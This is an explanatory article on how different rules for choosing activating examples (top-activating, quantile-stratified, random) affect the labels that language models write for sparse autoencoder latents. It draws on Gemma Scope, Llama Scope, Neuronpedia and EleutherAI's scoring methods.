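# Choosing activating examples for explaining sparse autoencoder latents

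## How a latent gets its label, and where the choice of examples enters

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on a language model's internal activity to break that activity into parts, called latents, that a person can name. One autoencoder may have a million latents, too many for people to inspect by hand, so a second language model labels them. It receives a few dozen short passages on which a latent is active and writes a phrase for what the passages have in common. Those passages are a small sample of the ones available, and different ways of choosing them can lead to different phrases for the same latent and different scores when someone tests the phrases.

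### Sparse autoencoders and latents

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each layer, represents every token as a vector of numbers. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, that vector has 4,096 entries. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often fires in several unrelated contexts. A common hypothesis is that the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, with each concept having its own direction and only a few concepts active on any one token. A sparse autoencoder is meant to recover those directions without anyone listing the concepts in advance.

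Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, write the autoencoder as an encoder followed by a decoder:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

Here $x$ is the language model's vector for one token, with $n$ entries, and $f(x)$ has $M$ entries, where $M$ is much larger than $n$. Each of the $M$ hidden units is a latent. $f_i(x)$ is the activation of latent $i$ on that token, and column $i$ of $W_{dec}$ is the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, in proportion to its activation. Many papers call the hidden unit a "feature". Lieberum and colleagues prefer "latent", because "feature" also refers to a concept inside the language model, and the hidden unit may not match that concept.

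In Gemma Scope, training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|f(x)\|_0$$

where the squared distance measures how badly the reconstruction misses and $\|f(x)\|_0$ counts the latents that are not zero. Every latent that fires on a token therefore adds $\lambda$ to the loss, and it has to cut the reconstruction error by more than that to earn its place.

This is why most latents are zero on nearly all text. In a dictionary (the usual name for one trained autoencoder) with 131,072 latents, of which 50 fire on a typical token, the average latent fires on about one token in 2,600, but rates vary widely between latents. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, ran dictionaries of this size for the model Gemma 2 9B over 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, a public text corpus. In an average layer, 30% of the latents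 fired no more than 200 times and 15% never fired. These shares depended partly on the choice of text. They fell to 15% and 1% on the Pile, a corpus closer to the dictionaries' training data.

### Gemma Scope and Llama Scope

Gemma Scope is Google DeepMind's collection of dictionaries for its Gemma 2 models. The main release has more than 400 dictionaries, with over 30 million latents. It covers every layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models and a few layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. In each layer of the two smaller models, Lieberum and colleagues trained dictionaries on three sites: the output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP (the layer's feed-forward block) and the residual stream, which carries information from one layer to the next. Each dictionary has between about 16,000 and about a million latents. All of them use the JumpReLU activation function, which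 gives each latent its own learned threshold. Values above the threshold pass through unchanged, and values below it become zero, so even the weakest recorded activation exceeds the latent's threshold. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to the Gemma 3 models, but Paulo and colleagues used the Gemma 2 dictionaries.

Llama Scope covers the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, trained 256 dictionaries: 32 layers, four sites in each, and two widths, 32K and 128K latents. Three of the sites are the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output. At the remaining one sits a transcoder, which takes the input of the MLP and predicts the MLP's output instead of reconstructing its own input. During training a rule called TopK kept the 50 most active latents on each token and set the rest to zero, so a latent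 could go silent merely because others were stronger. He and colleagues afterwards replaced that rule with a fixed threshold, chosen so that 50 latents fire on average. In use, then, Llama Scope dictionaries are also of the JumpReLU kind. (For the labels in their own evaluation, they gave the labelling model each latent's 20 most strongly activating contexts.)

Paulo and colleagues also labelled latents of Llama 3.1 8B, but they used dictionaries they had trained themselves, so their Llama figures do not describe Llama Scope.

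### From recorded activations to a label

Paulo and colleagues first run the language model over the 10 million tokens, in chunks of 256, and record where each latent is non-zero and how strongly it fires. This gives each latent an activation distribution, which is all its activating examples ordered by strength. For each latent, they then pick 40 passages of 32 tokens, in which the firing token can appear anywhere. This set-up does not handle latents that depend on a longer stretch of text, which Paulo and colleagues leave for future work.

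Each passage goes into the prompt whole. Double angle brackets enclose the tokens on which the latent fires, with neighbouring firing tokens inside one pair, and a list of those tokens and their activation values follows. For an invented latent that responds to talk of harvests, one entry would look roughly like this:

```
Example 1: combines began the wheat <<harvest>> in late July
Activations: (" harvest", 9.6)
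```

The explainer, the model that writes the label, receives instructions to describe the pattern briefly, without listing alternatives or mentioning the brackets, along with a few worked examples of the format. The instructions also allow it to skip uninformative examples without comment. This could matter a lot when the 40 passages are varied, since the explainer may either ignore those that don't fit or broaden the label to cover them. In the main experiments the explainer was Llama 3.1 70B Instruct.

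Forty passages of 32 tokens make 1,280 tokens of text. If a latent fires in 4,000 passages, a prompt with forty of them leaves out 99% of its activating examples.

A label is one model's summary of one sample, and either the model or the sample can change. Neuronpedia, a public website with pages for individual latents, lists two labels for latent 4895 of a layer-15 dictionary in Llama Scope. GPT-4o mini wrote "questions and inquiries that seek precise information or clarification", and Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote "phrases that introduce explanations or answers, typically following a question or setup". The first label ties the latent to the question, while the second ties it to the lead-in to the reply. The difference Neuronpedia records between them is the explainer model. Choosing different examples keeps the explainer and the prompt the same and changes only which passages fill the 40 places.

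### Three rules for filling the forty places

Suppose the invented harvest latent has twelve activating examples, and the explainer receives four of them. The table orders the passages by their highest activation, shows the word that activates the latent in bold, and ticks the passages each rule would pick.

| Rank | Passage | Activation | Top-activating | Quantile-stratified | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
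| 1 | combines began the wheat **harvest** in late July | 9.6 | ✓ | | |
| 2 | the barley **harvest** came in dry and early | 9.1 | ✓ | ✓ | |
| 3 | rain delayed the rice **harvest** by two weeks | 8.7 | ✓ | | |
| 4 | a poor potato **harvest** drove prices up | 8.2 | ✓ | | ✓ |
| 5 | pickers arrive for the grape **harvest** | 6.9 | | ✓ | |
| 6 | the olive **harvest** starts in October | 6.3 | | | |
| 7 | a village fair to mark the end of **harvest** | 5.4 | | | ✓ |
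| 8 | she **harvested** honey from both hives | 4.6 | | | ✓ |
| 9 | limits on the annual salmon **harvest** | 3.8 | | ✓ | |
| 10 | surgeons **harvest** the kidney within hours | 2.9 | | | |
| 11 | apps that **harvest** users' contact lists | 2.2 | | ✓ | |
| 12 | years of practice finally bore **fruit** | 1.6 | | | ✓ |

Top-activating sampling takes the passages that activate the latent most strongly, here ranks 1 to 4, which are all about field crops. The same recorded activations always give the same prompt.

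Quantile-stratified sampling divides the ordered list into bands with equal numbers of passages and draws the same number from each. In the table, the bands are ranks 1–3, 4–6, 7–9 and 10–12, with one passage drawn from each. At full size there are usually ten bands, called deciles, and drawing four passages from each gives the 40. The bands can cover very unequal ranges of activation.

Random sampling gives every activating example the same chance of being picked, regardless of its activation strength. The draw in the table happened to miss the three strongest passages, and another draw would give a different set.

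If the latent's threshold is 1.5, a passage about a hay barn on which the raw value reached only 1.2 would count as non-activating. It would not appear in the table, so no rule could pick it.

Random and quantile-stratified sampling are more similar than the small table suggests. Forty random draws from a long list contain four passages from each decile on average, and the quantile rule guarantees exactly four. The random count has a standard deviation of about 1.9. The chance that a random sample of forty contains nothing from the strongest decile is $0.9^{40}$, or about 1.5%, and roughly one sample in seven misses at least one decile. Stratifying prevents these gaps without changing the average mix.

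Top-activating sampling differs more from the other two rules when the latent fires often. With 4,000 activating examples, the 40 strongest are the top 1%, and with 200 they are the top 20%. With 40 or fewer, the explainer sees the same passages under all three rules, so the choice of rule matters little for the rarest latents.

### Testing a label: detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues treat a label as a classifier that should let a reader tell passages on which the latent fires from passages on which it does not. The reader in the pipeline is another language model, the scorer. It works through 100 activating passages, ten from each decile, and 100 non-activating ones. It takes five shuffled passages at a time and returns a 1 or a 0 for each. *Automated Interpretability*, the PyPI page for the code library that grew out of this work, describes a sampler that keeps the test passages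 separate from those the explainer receives.

In detection, the question is whether the whole passage activates the latent. Say the label is "the harvesting of crops", and the scorer receives this item:

```
quotas cut this year's scallop harvest by half
```

The invented latent fires here, so the correct answer is 1. A scorer that reads "crops" literally will answer 0, which lowers the label's score.

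In fuzzing, the passage arrives with some tokens already marked, and the question is whether the marks are right:

```
quotas cut this year's scallop <<harvest>> by half
```

The right answer is again 1. If several tokens are marked, the answer is 1 only when all of them fit the label. Items whose right answer is 0 need false marks, which researchers have made in two ways. Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* page describes marking random tokens in non-activating passages, in the same proportion as in the activating ones. EleutherAI, the research group to which most of the pipeline's creators belong, had earlier put the false marks inside activating passages, for example on "cut" in the scallop sentence. That test is harder because the topic of the passage no longer reveals the answer.

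The two scores can disagree sharply. Paulo and colleagues report a latent in layer 8 of Gemma 2 9B that fires mostly on the word "is" in sentences such as "This is needed because Magento". Its label describes verbs that link a subject to additional information, often in a formal or descriptive tone. The label scored 0.9 on fuzzing, because a marked "is" fits that description. It scored 0.43 on detection, because almost any sentence contains such a verb and the label doesn't specify which of those sentences activate the latent. A high fuzzing score with a low detection score suggests that the label identifies the right token but gets the context wrong.

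Both scores are also much cheaper than simulation, an older method in which a model predicts the latent's activation on every token. Paulo and colleagues report a saving of a factor of five or more. They also had people rate 81 labels against passages. The rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.59 for detection and 0.60 for simulation. This agreement is decent, but far from strong enough for either score to replace human judgement.

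### What the accuracy figure contains

Two rates make up each score. Recall is the share of activating examples that the scorer accepts, given the label. Specificity is the share of non-activating passages that it rejects. When the test has equal numbers of both kinds,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{recall} + \text{specificity}}{2}$$

A scorer that always answers 1 has a recall of 1 and a specificity of 0, which average to an accuracy of 0.5. Random guessing also gives 0.5. When Paulo and colleagues tested labels at random, the median was 0.51 on both detection and fuzzing, close to the expected 0.5. Averaging the two rates also keeps this baseline at 0.5 when a test has unequal numbers of activating and non-activating passages. EleutherAI's first detection runs used 50 activating passages and 20 non-activating ones, so a scorer that always answered 1 would have been right 71% of the time,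 but its averaged accuracy would still have been 0.5.

Paulo and colleagues used these scores to choose other parts of the prompt, working with a 131,072-latent Gemma Scope dictionary. Median fuzzing accuracy was 0.73 with ten passages in the prompt, 0.74 with twenty, 0.76 with forty and 0.75 with sixty, so there was little reason to go beyond forty. Leaving out the list of activation values lowered the median from 0.76 to 0.75. These differences provide a scale for judging any effect of the sampling rule.

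An even split of passages is also very unlike ordinary text. If a latent fires in one passage out of a thousand, and its label has a recall of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, the label's accuracy on an even split is 0.875. But among 100,000 passages of running text, the scorer would accept 80 of the 100 activating passages and 4,995 of the other 99,900, so fewer than 2% of the passages it accepted would activate the latent. Small losses of specificity barely change the score, but they can matter a great deal to anyone who uses the label to search for text.

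The average of recall and specificity also doesn't show whether a label is too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". A label that mentions only "stop" is too broad, because it accepts many other examples along with all the activating ones. A label that mentions "stop" after "don't" is too narrow, because it misses the cases with "won't". Suppose the broad label has a recall of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and the narrow one has the reverse. Both score 0.80, so recall and specificity have to be checked separately to see which way each label errs.

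## The case for showing the strongest examples

Researchers who show the explainer only the strongest passages expect the pattern to be clearest there. A mix of unrelated directions may happen to push a latent just over its threshold, but it is much less likely to push the latent to several times that level. From the four strongest passages of the invented harvest latent, an explainer would probably write "harvests of field crops". If the passages about the kidney and the users' contact lists were among the four, it would have to ignore them or write something vaguer, such as "collecting things". Showing only the strongest passages is meant to produce short, specific labels, and sometimes it does. For one food latent, Paulo and colleagues found that the top examples gave the better label.

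Top passages also take little storage. While the language model runs over a corpus, a program can keep the 20 strongest passages for each latent and drop the weakest whenever it finds a stronger one. For a dictionary with 131,072 latents, that makes 2.6 million passages, while a full record of 10 million tokens, with 50 latents active on each, has 500 million entries. Random samples can save space too. A program can keep one of fixed size in a single pass by letting each new passage replace a stored one with a probability that falls as it sees more passages, and it can estimate the deciles from that sample.

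People who look up a latent usually see its strongest passages first, too. Neuronpedia has a dashboard (a page with a latent's labels and examples) for a latent that fires on the word "top". Its list starts with a woodcut at the top of a post (activation 24.56), a button near the top of a page and the top of a hill, and the fifth passage still reaches 22.46. If the explainer has read the same list, a visitor can check the label against it in seconds. But this dashboard has two labels, "objects located at the top of something" and "occurrences of the word 'top' in various contexts", and the first five passages fit both. To choose between them, a visitor would have to look further down the list, perhaps for a top speed or a top ten.

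### From GPT-2 neurons to sparse autoencoders

The practice comes from work on individual neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 XL. They ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts through GPT-2 XL and, for each neuron, kept the five with the highest activation on any single token. They then gave GPT-4 those excerpts as a list, with one token and its activation per line.

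Researchers explaining neurons had a good reason to look at the strongest examples. A GPT-2 neuron's activation is almost never exactly zero, so nearly every excerpt activates it a little, and a random sample would consist mostly of weak activations with no clear pattern. A latent's threshold already screens out such values, so the argument for discarding all but the strongest examples is weaker for latents than for neurons.

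The results for neurons were mixed. OpenAI reported more than 1,000 neurons (about 0.3% of the total) whose labels scored at least 0.8, which meant that, according to GPT-4, the label accounted for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior". *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the same labels against a stricter standard, that a neuron should activate on every string that refers to the concept and on no others, and found that even the most confident labels had high error rates.

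Labels based on such extreme examples can be too broad as well as too narrow. Bills and colleagues credit Leo Gao with first noticing that the explanations were overly broad. Five strong excerpts show where a neuron fires but include no similar text where it doesn't, so they give the explainer no evidence that a label is too broad.

Neuronpedia inherited the method of showing the strongest examples when it began in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, using OpenAI's data and code. It later moved on to sparse autoencoders. Its early labels for latents came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, and *Announcing Neuronpedia platform for accelerating research* described them as "not currently amazing".

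### Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope

Neuronpedia tags each label with the method that produced it. The original Gemma Scope labels have the tag "oai_token-act-pair". Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* page describes this method as OpenAI's code with its default prompts, adapted to newer models by Johnny Lin, who created the site. GPT-4o mini typically wrote the automatic labels, including "references to the name 'Max'" for a latent in layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B.

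Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) call the method behind these labels MaxAct in *FADE*, a framework for testing labels. The name covers any procedure in which the explainer reads the samples with the highest activations. Neuronpedia's settings do not give the number of samples GPT-4o mini read for Gemma Scope. OpenAI's original procedure used five, but the number for Gemma Scope may have been different.

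In June 2025 Neuronpedia changed its main method. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, gives three reasons, and none of them is about weak activations:

- The old method left out the top positive logits, which are the output tokens that the latent promotes most. For one Gemma Scope latent it produced a mix of locations, political words and code. The top logits were all cities, and the new label is "cities".
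- Some latents are better described by the token that comes next. The old method labelled one of them "citation numbers", even with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the explainer. In every example the next token was "8", and the new label is "say 8".
- The old labels were wordy. One of them took 23 words where the new method wrote "sounds".

The new method, np_max-act-logits, still relies on the strongest activation. According to its Neuronpedia page, it gives the explainer 24 tokens around the strongest activation, the strongest token itself and the top ten logits. Lin ran it on layers 16 to 25 of the Gemma 2 2B transcoders. He warned that it might miss subtle patterns across longer texts, although he had not yet found an example.

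These labels are probably short in large part because the explainer was told to be brief. The old method also used strong examples, but its labels were long. For one transcoder latent, Neuronpedia records that Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote "references to detailed explanations or descriptions" under the old method and "detail" under np_max-act, a similar concise method. For another, it lists "code snippets" and "code". The same explainer model wrote both labels in each pair. An explainer could also follow the instruction to be brief when given random examples.

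A short label can also leave out part of what activates a latent. Puri and colleagues describe a Gemma Scope latent, labeled "belt", that fires on the expression "under someone's belt". When a language model wrote new text from that label, the text did not reliably activate the latent. The label still did well on passages from an existing corpus, because the strongly activating ones contained the word. A person who checks the label against the top passages will find "belt" in all of them and may well accept the label.

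Strong examples also don't always lead different explainers to the same label. Neuronpedia lists a latent in layer 21 of Llama Scope that both Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled "consciousness". But for a latent in layer 0 of Gemma Scope, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote "con" and GPT-4.1 nano wrote "science/tech". The passage displayed for this second latent comes from a medical study and contains the phrase "non-consecutively included", so Gemini seems to have labelled part of a word and GPT-4.1 nano the subject of the text.

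Neuronpedia revised many of its Gemma Scope labels again in November 2025. In *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*, it announced a "General Explainer", designed for reasoning models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, and listed new labels for 29 of the more than 400 dictionaries, including three for the 27-billion-parameter model. Anyone who studies the Neuronpedia labels for that model is therefore probably working with labels made by different methods, and has to check the tags.

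Gemma Scope 2, the successor suite, also uses a general explainer. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) announced dashboards for more than 64 million of its latents in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*. Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general* page shows labels that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote for some of them. The settings are again 24 tokens around the maximum activation and ten logits, but the prompt has fewer instructions and examples.

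One of those labels mistakenly contains Gemini's working, including the prompt's list of the ten strongest tokens: "Lookout", "alan", "something", "locked" four times, "time" twice and "DIAG". Two of the four instances of "locked" are followed by "must", and both seem to come from repeats of one phrase. If ten passages are the norm, a text that recurs in the corpus can take up several of the places, since its copies activate the latent about equally strongly. Removing duplicates beforehand would help, and is compatible with top-activating sampling.

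The labels Neuronpedia has displayed for Gemma Scope in 2026 were still generated mostly from the passages that activate each latent most strongly, using several different prompts. An April 2026 copy of Neuronpedia's documentation on Ecosyste.ms gives users other options: it recommends EleutherAI's library, now called Delphi, for labelling at high volume, and a separate script for OpenAI's method.

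### The ratings in Llama Scope

He and colleagues used top examples to judge the dictionaries themselves. For each latent they tested, they sent GPT-4o the 20 most activating contexts and got back a description and a monosemanticity rating from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (a clear pattern without exceptions). A latent is monosemantic if it responds to a single concept. About 10% of the latents were rated not interpretable.

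That figure is encouraging, but it only reflects GPT-4o's judgment of whether twenty contexts had something in common. GPT-4o wrote the description from the same twenty contexts and did not have to use it to predict where the latent fires in new text, as a scorer does in detection. The invented harvest latent could get a 5 for its field crops even though it also fires on kidneys and contact lists.

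The twenty strongest contexts also cover very little of what a latent does. In a 32K dictionary with 50 active latents per token, the average latent fires on about one token in 650, or some 15,000 times in 10 million tokens. He and colleagues also warn about weakly activating samples, which these contexts leave out. Their 10% is best read as the share of latents without a clear pattern even in their strongest contexts, and the share without one across the whole activation distribution could be higher.

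Human raters can run into the same problem. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Top Activations* that crowdsourced evaluations of labels are unreliable partly because they typically cover only the highest-activating inputs.

### Can a maximum be untypical?

The oldest objection to showing the strongest examples is that they may look quite unlike typical ones. For example, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, but a typical sequence has about 60. Someone who studied only the most likely sequence would conclude that the coin never lands tails.

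Something similar can happen with a latent because its activation is a sum. Suppose the word "harvest" contributes 4 to the activation, the name of a crop adds 3 and the style of a farming report adds 2. A passage with all three reaches 9, while the word alone reaches 4, which is still far above the threshold of 1.5. With enough text, the strongest passages will all have all three. The explainer then cannot infer from them that the word alone is enough, and it may write "reports on crop harvests" for a latent that mostly fires on "harvest" in other contexts.

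The forty strongest passages become more extreme as the corpus grows, so two people who use the same rule on corpora of different sizes may get different labels. A random sample of forty, by contrast, looks much the same whether it comes from 3 million tokens or 300 million.

Defenders of top examples reply that passages shouldn't all count equally, because strong activations affect the model more. Removing the latent moves the reconstruction by a distance proportional to $f_i(x)$, so the squared distance is proportional to $f_i(x)^2$. In the harvest table, the strongest passage has six times the activation of the weakest and 36 times the squared effect. The top four of the twelve passages account for 51% of the total activation and 65% of the total squared activation. On this view, a label that fits the field crops but misses the kidney captures most of what the latent contributes.

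A person who wants to know what a latent does when it is strongly active, for instance before amplifying it to steer the model, may reasonably care little about weak activations. Removing small activations also tends to damage a model's predictions less than removing large ones, but it still does some damage, and other parts of the model may rely on those small values. There is separate evidence on whether weak activations carry the same meaning as strong ones.

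Even if examples should be weighted by activation strength, that doesn't justify showing only the strongest ones. Suppose a latent has 4,000 activating examples whose strengths follow an exponential distribution. The strongest forty, or 1%, would account for only about 6% of the total activation and 16% of the total squared activation. By either measure, most of the latent's effect would come from passages the explainer never sees. The argument from importance therefore supports sampling examples in proportion to their strength, which would favour stronger examples without excluding weaker ones. The top forty would account for most of the latent's effect only if the distribution had a much heavier tail.

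## The case for spreading examples by quantile or at random

Researchers who spread the examples out want a label that covers weak activations as well as strong ones, because readers should be able to tell from the label when the latent is active. An explainer can't describe uses of the latent that are missing from its examples. In the harvest table, five of the twelve passages are about honey, salmon, a kidney, contact lists and years of practice rather than crops. An explainer given only the top four passages would get none of these five.

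A well-known latent in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet is called the Golden Gate Bridge feature because the passages that activate it most strongly are about the bridge. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* warns that such names give "a false sense of security", because the bridge is irrelevant most of the time the latent fires. The same notes praise Golden Gate Claude, a version of the model in which Anthropic turned this latent up. The name may help someone predict the effect of steering with the latent and still be a poor guide to where the latent is active.

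Paulo and colleagues give a statistical reason to care more about where a latent fires than how strongly. They argue that because a latent is zero on nearly all text, a predictor could capture most of its variance by outputting the latent's average non-zero activation wherever it predicts the latent will fire, and zero everywhere else.

How much this captures depends on how widely the activations vary. Suppose the latent fires on a small share $p$ of tokens, and that when it fires its activation has mean $m$ and mean square $s$. Its variance is then about $ps$. A predictor that is always right about where the latent fires leaves an error of $p(s - m^2)$, so the share of the variance it captures is about

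$$\frac{m^2}{s}$$

For the twelve values in the harvest table, the share is 82%. If the activations follow an exponential distribution, $s$ is twice $m^2$ and the share is only 50%. The argument therefore works well for latents with fairly even activations, and less well for those with a long tail of strong ones.

### What a random sample can catch

Suppose a latent has a second use that makes up a share $q$ of its activating examples. The chance that forty random draws include at least one example of that use is $1 - (1-q)^{40}$, which is 98.5% for a 10% share, 87% for 5% and 33% for 1%. One example may not be enough, since the explainer can skip examples that seem uninformative. The chance of drawing at least two is 92% for a 10% share, 60% for 5% and 6% for 1%.

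These odds don't depend on how strongly the second use activates the latent. By contrast, for a latent with 4,000 activating examples, top-activating sampling could omit a use that accounts for 90% of them if none of that use's examples are in the top 1%.

Quantile-stratified sampling gives similar odds, and does better when a use is concentrated at one level of activation. If the passages about contact lists fill the weakest decile, a quantile sample of forty always includes four of them. A random draw of forty includes four on average and rarely misses the decile altogether. This small difference is consistent with the nearly equal scores that Paulo and colleagues measured for the two rules.

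Stratifying matters more when the prompt is short. The table shows how well random samples of different sizes cover the ten deciles.

| Random passages | Average per decile | Chance of missing a given decile | Average number of deciles missed | Chance of covering all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 35% | 3.5 | 0.04% |
| 20 | 2 | 12% | 1.2 | 21% |
| 40 | 4 | 1.5% | 0.15 | 86% |

With ten passages, the quantile rule takes one from each decile, while a random draw typically misses three or four deciles. Ten is a realistic number because EleutherAI tried random samples of ten, twenty and forty in its early experiments.

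Collecting examples evenly across quantiles doesn't guarantee that the explainer's prompt will include every quantile. When Paulo and colleagues wrote labels for what a latent does to the model's output, they gathered 40 passages per latent, eight from each fifth of the activation distribution. They then gave the explainer ten at random and kept thirty for scoring. A prompt contained two passages from each fifth on average, but about 36% of such random draws leave out at least one fifth entirely. They also cut each passage off at the first token on which the latent fired, so a passage could belong to the top fifth because of a stronger activation on a later token that wasn't in the prompt.

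### Anthropic's forty-nine examples

Paulo and colleagues adopted Anthropic's practice of spreading examples. In 2023 Anthropic's researchers trained sparse autoencoders on a one-layer language model and had Claude 2 label the latents. In earlier work they had judged neurons mainly by their strongest examples. They had come to see this as a weakness, because many neurons that respond to several unrelated things appear to respond to only one when the weaker examples are left out.

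In a first check by hand, an annotator rated examples from across the activation range, one level at a time, without knowing which units were latents and which were neurons. On a rubric that went up to 14, the median rating was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the annotator could not even form a hypothesis about the unit. A spread sample is only useful if there is a pattern to find in it, and there usually was one for the latents but not for most of these neurons.

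For the automatic labels, Claude 2 received 49 examples per latent:

- ten from the interval with the highest activations
- two from each of twelve other intervals, 24 in all
- five completely random passages
- ten in which the tokens that activate the latent most strongly appeared in different contexts

The prompt included each example's interval and the output tokens that the latent promotes and suppresses most. The researchers rounded all activations to a scale from 0 to 9. They removed examples that appeared in more than one interval, then dropped the few latents left with fewer than twenty examples.

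This set of 49 examples is already a mixture. Only 34 come from chosen levels of activation, and 10 of those are from the top. The other 15 help show where the latent doesn't fire, which is a separate aim from covering its range.

### Equal counts and equal widths

Anthropic spaced its intervals evenly between zero and the latent's maximum activation, so each covers the same width of activation but may contain any number of passages. Both EleutherAI and Paulo et al. describe these intervals as quantiles, but quantiles such as deciles each contain the same number of passages.

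The distinction hardly matters in the harvest table, because the activations fall steadily from 9.6 to 1.6. Four bands of equal width would contain four, three, three and two passages, from strongest to weakest, instead of three each.

With many more weak passages than strong ones, the two schemes come apart. Take a latent with 4,000 activating examples whose strengths follow an exponential distribution. The strongest is likely to be about 8.9 times the average. Ten bands of equal width would then hold roughly these numbers of passages:

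| Band, from weakest to strongest | Passages in the band | Passages drawn, at up to four per band |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,360 | 4 |
| 2 | 970 | 4 |
| 3 | 400 | 4 |
| 4 | 160 | 4 |
| 5 | 70 | 4 |
| 6 | 30 | 4 |
| 7 | 11 | 4 |
| 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 9 and 10 together | 3 | 3 |

The top two bands have fewer than four examples each, so the sample has 35 passages instead of 40. Bands 4 to 10, the strongest, contain only 7% of the latent's activating examples but supply 23 of the 35 passages, while the weakest band contains 59% and supplies four. With deciles, that strongest 7% would supply about three of the 40 passages.

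Sampling by decile has the opposite weakness. For this latent, the strongest decile covers about three quarters of the activation range, from 2.3 times the average up to the maximum, but only four passages represent it. If the latent's meaning changes within that decile, four passages may not be enough to show it.

Equal-width bands are also sensitive to a single extreme passage. If one passage had twice the activation of the next strongest, it would double the width of every band. The weakest band would then hold 83% of the examples, and the upper half of the range would contain only that one passage. Deciles would barely change, so equal-count bands are safer for an automatic pipeline that labels thousands of latents without anyone looking at their distributions.

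### Where the rules converge

The examples chosen by the three rules overlap more for latents that fire rarely. If a latent has $N$ activating examples, a random sample of forty contains on average $40 \times 40 / N$ of the forty strongest. Sampling by deciles gives the same average for the values in this table.

| Activating examples | Share covered by the forty strongest | How many of them a random sample of forty contains, on average |
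|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1% | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 4% | 1.6 |
| 200 | 20% | 8 |
| 80 | 50% | 20 |
| 40 | 100% | 40 |

When a latent has 4,000 activating examples, about two in three random samples of forty contain none of the forty strongest passages. An explainer given the strongest passages and another given one of these samples would label the same latent from entirely different text. With 200 examples, the two sets would share about eight passages on average.

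The same formula gives the overlap between two random samples. Two teams that label a frequent latent from separate random draws will therefore rarely read the same passages, though the mix of activation strengths will be similar. For others to reproduce a label exactly, a team has to record the passages it drew or the random seed.

The pipeline also has to set passages aside for testing. The sample settings on PyPI for an early version of EleutherAI's Delphi library allot 40 passages to the explainer and 100 to the scorer. According to PyPI, Delphi also saves the activations, their locations and the tokens. Researchers can draw both random and quantile samples from this saved data, so they can compare the two methods without rerunning the language model.

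When a latent has few examples, the order in which they are divided between the explainer and the scorer can change which examples a selection rule picks. Suppose a latent has 200 activating examples, or twenty per decile. If the explainer gets the forty strongest first, none from the top two deciles remain for the test. If the scorer's 100 passages are taken first, ten from each decile, the forty strongest that remain come from the top four deciles. "Top-activating" would then mean the top 40% of the distribution instead of the top 20%, and the difference between the rules would shrink.

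### When weak passages hide the pattern

The main objection to a spread sample is that weakly activating passages can make the pattern harder to see. Paulo and colleagues give the example of the food latent in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B. From the top examples, the explainer wrote a label about food and events involving food, often with leftovers, which scored 0.89 on both detection and fuzzing. From a random sample, it wrote that the tokens often come before or after prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity. That label scored 0.54 on detection and 0.57 on fuzzing, hardly better than a label chosen at random.

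Judging by the scores, many of the weak passages also involved food. On a test with equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages, an accuracy of 0.89 requires a recall of at least 0.78. If the 100 activating passages came evenly from all ten deciles, as in Paulo and colleagues' usual test, the scorer accepted at least 78 of them, including at least 28 of the 50 from the weaker half even if it accepted all 50 from the stronger half. Food was probably present in most of the random sample too, but the explainer missed it and described the grammar around the marked tokens instead.

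For other latents, most passages may really lack the pattern. If it appears only in the strongest 5%, a random sample of forty contains two clear cases on average, and 13% of samples contain none. An explainer looking for what the forty passages have in common would have little chance of finding the pattern.

Telling the explainer how strongly each passage activates the latent should help, because it can give the weak ones less weight. Anthropic did this by naming each passage's activation interval, and Paulo and colleagues' standard prompt lists the activation of every firing token. The food latent suggests that this information isn't always enough.

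### Mixing in strong examples

A more direct remedy is to add some of the strongest passages to a sample drawn from the whole activation range, so that the pattern stays visible. EleutherAI tried this in 2024 with twenty examples from a latent's top 200 and twenty from all its activating examples. It also tried drawing all forty from the top 200, which avoids the most extreme passages but still leaves out the weak ones. It favoured sampling evenly from all examples over using only the top ones, but drew no separate conclusion about the mixture.

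*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) uses a different mixture. Delisle and Tan study how a few unusually large values inside a language model distort the latents an autoencoder learns, and they label latents to see whether the distorted ones are harder to describe. The explainer receives up to ten top-activating examples and five from each quartile of the non-zero activations, for a maximum of thirty. Each example consists of the firing token and up to 32 tokens before it. The test examples come from separate articles and include up to fifty activating ones spread across the same quartiles. Delisle and Tan used this recipe for every latent, so their scores can be used to compare dictionaries but not to tell whether the ten top examples improved the labels.

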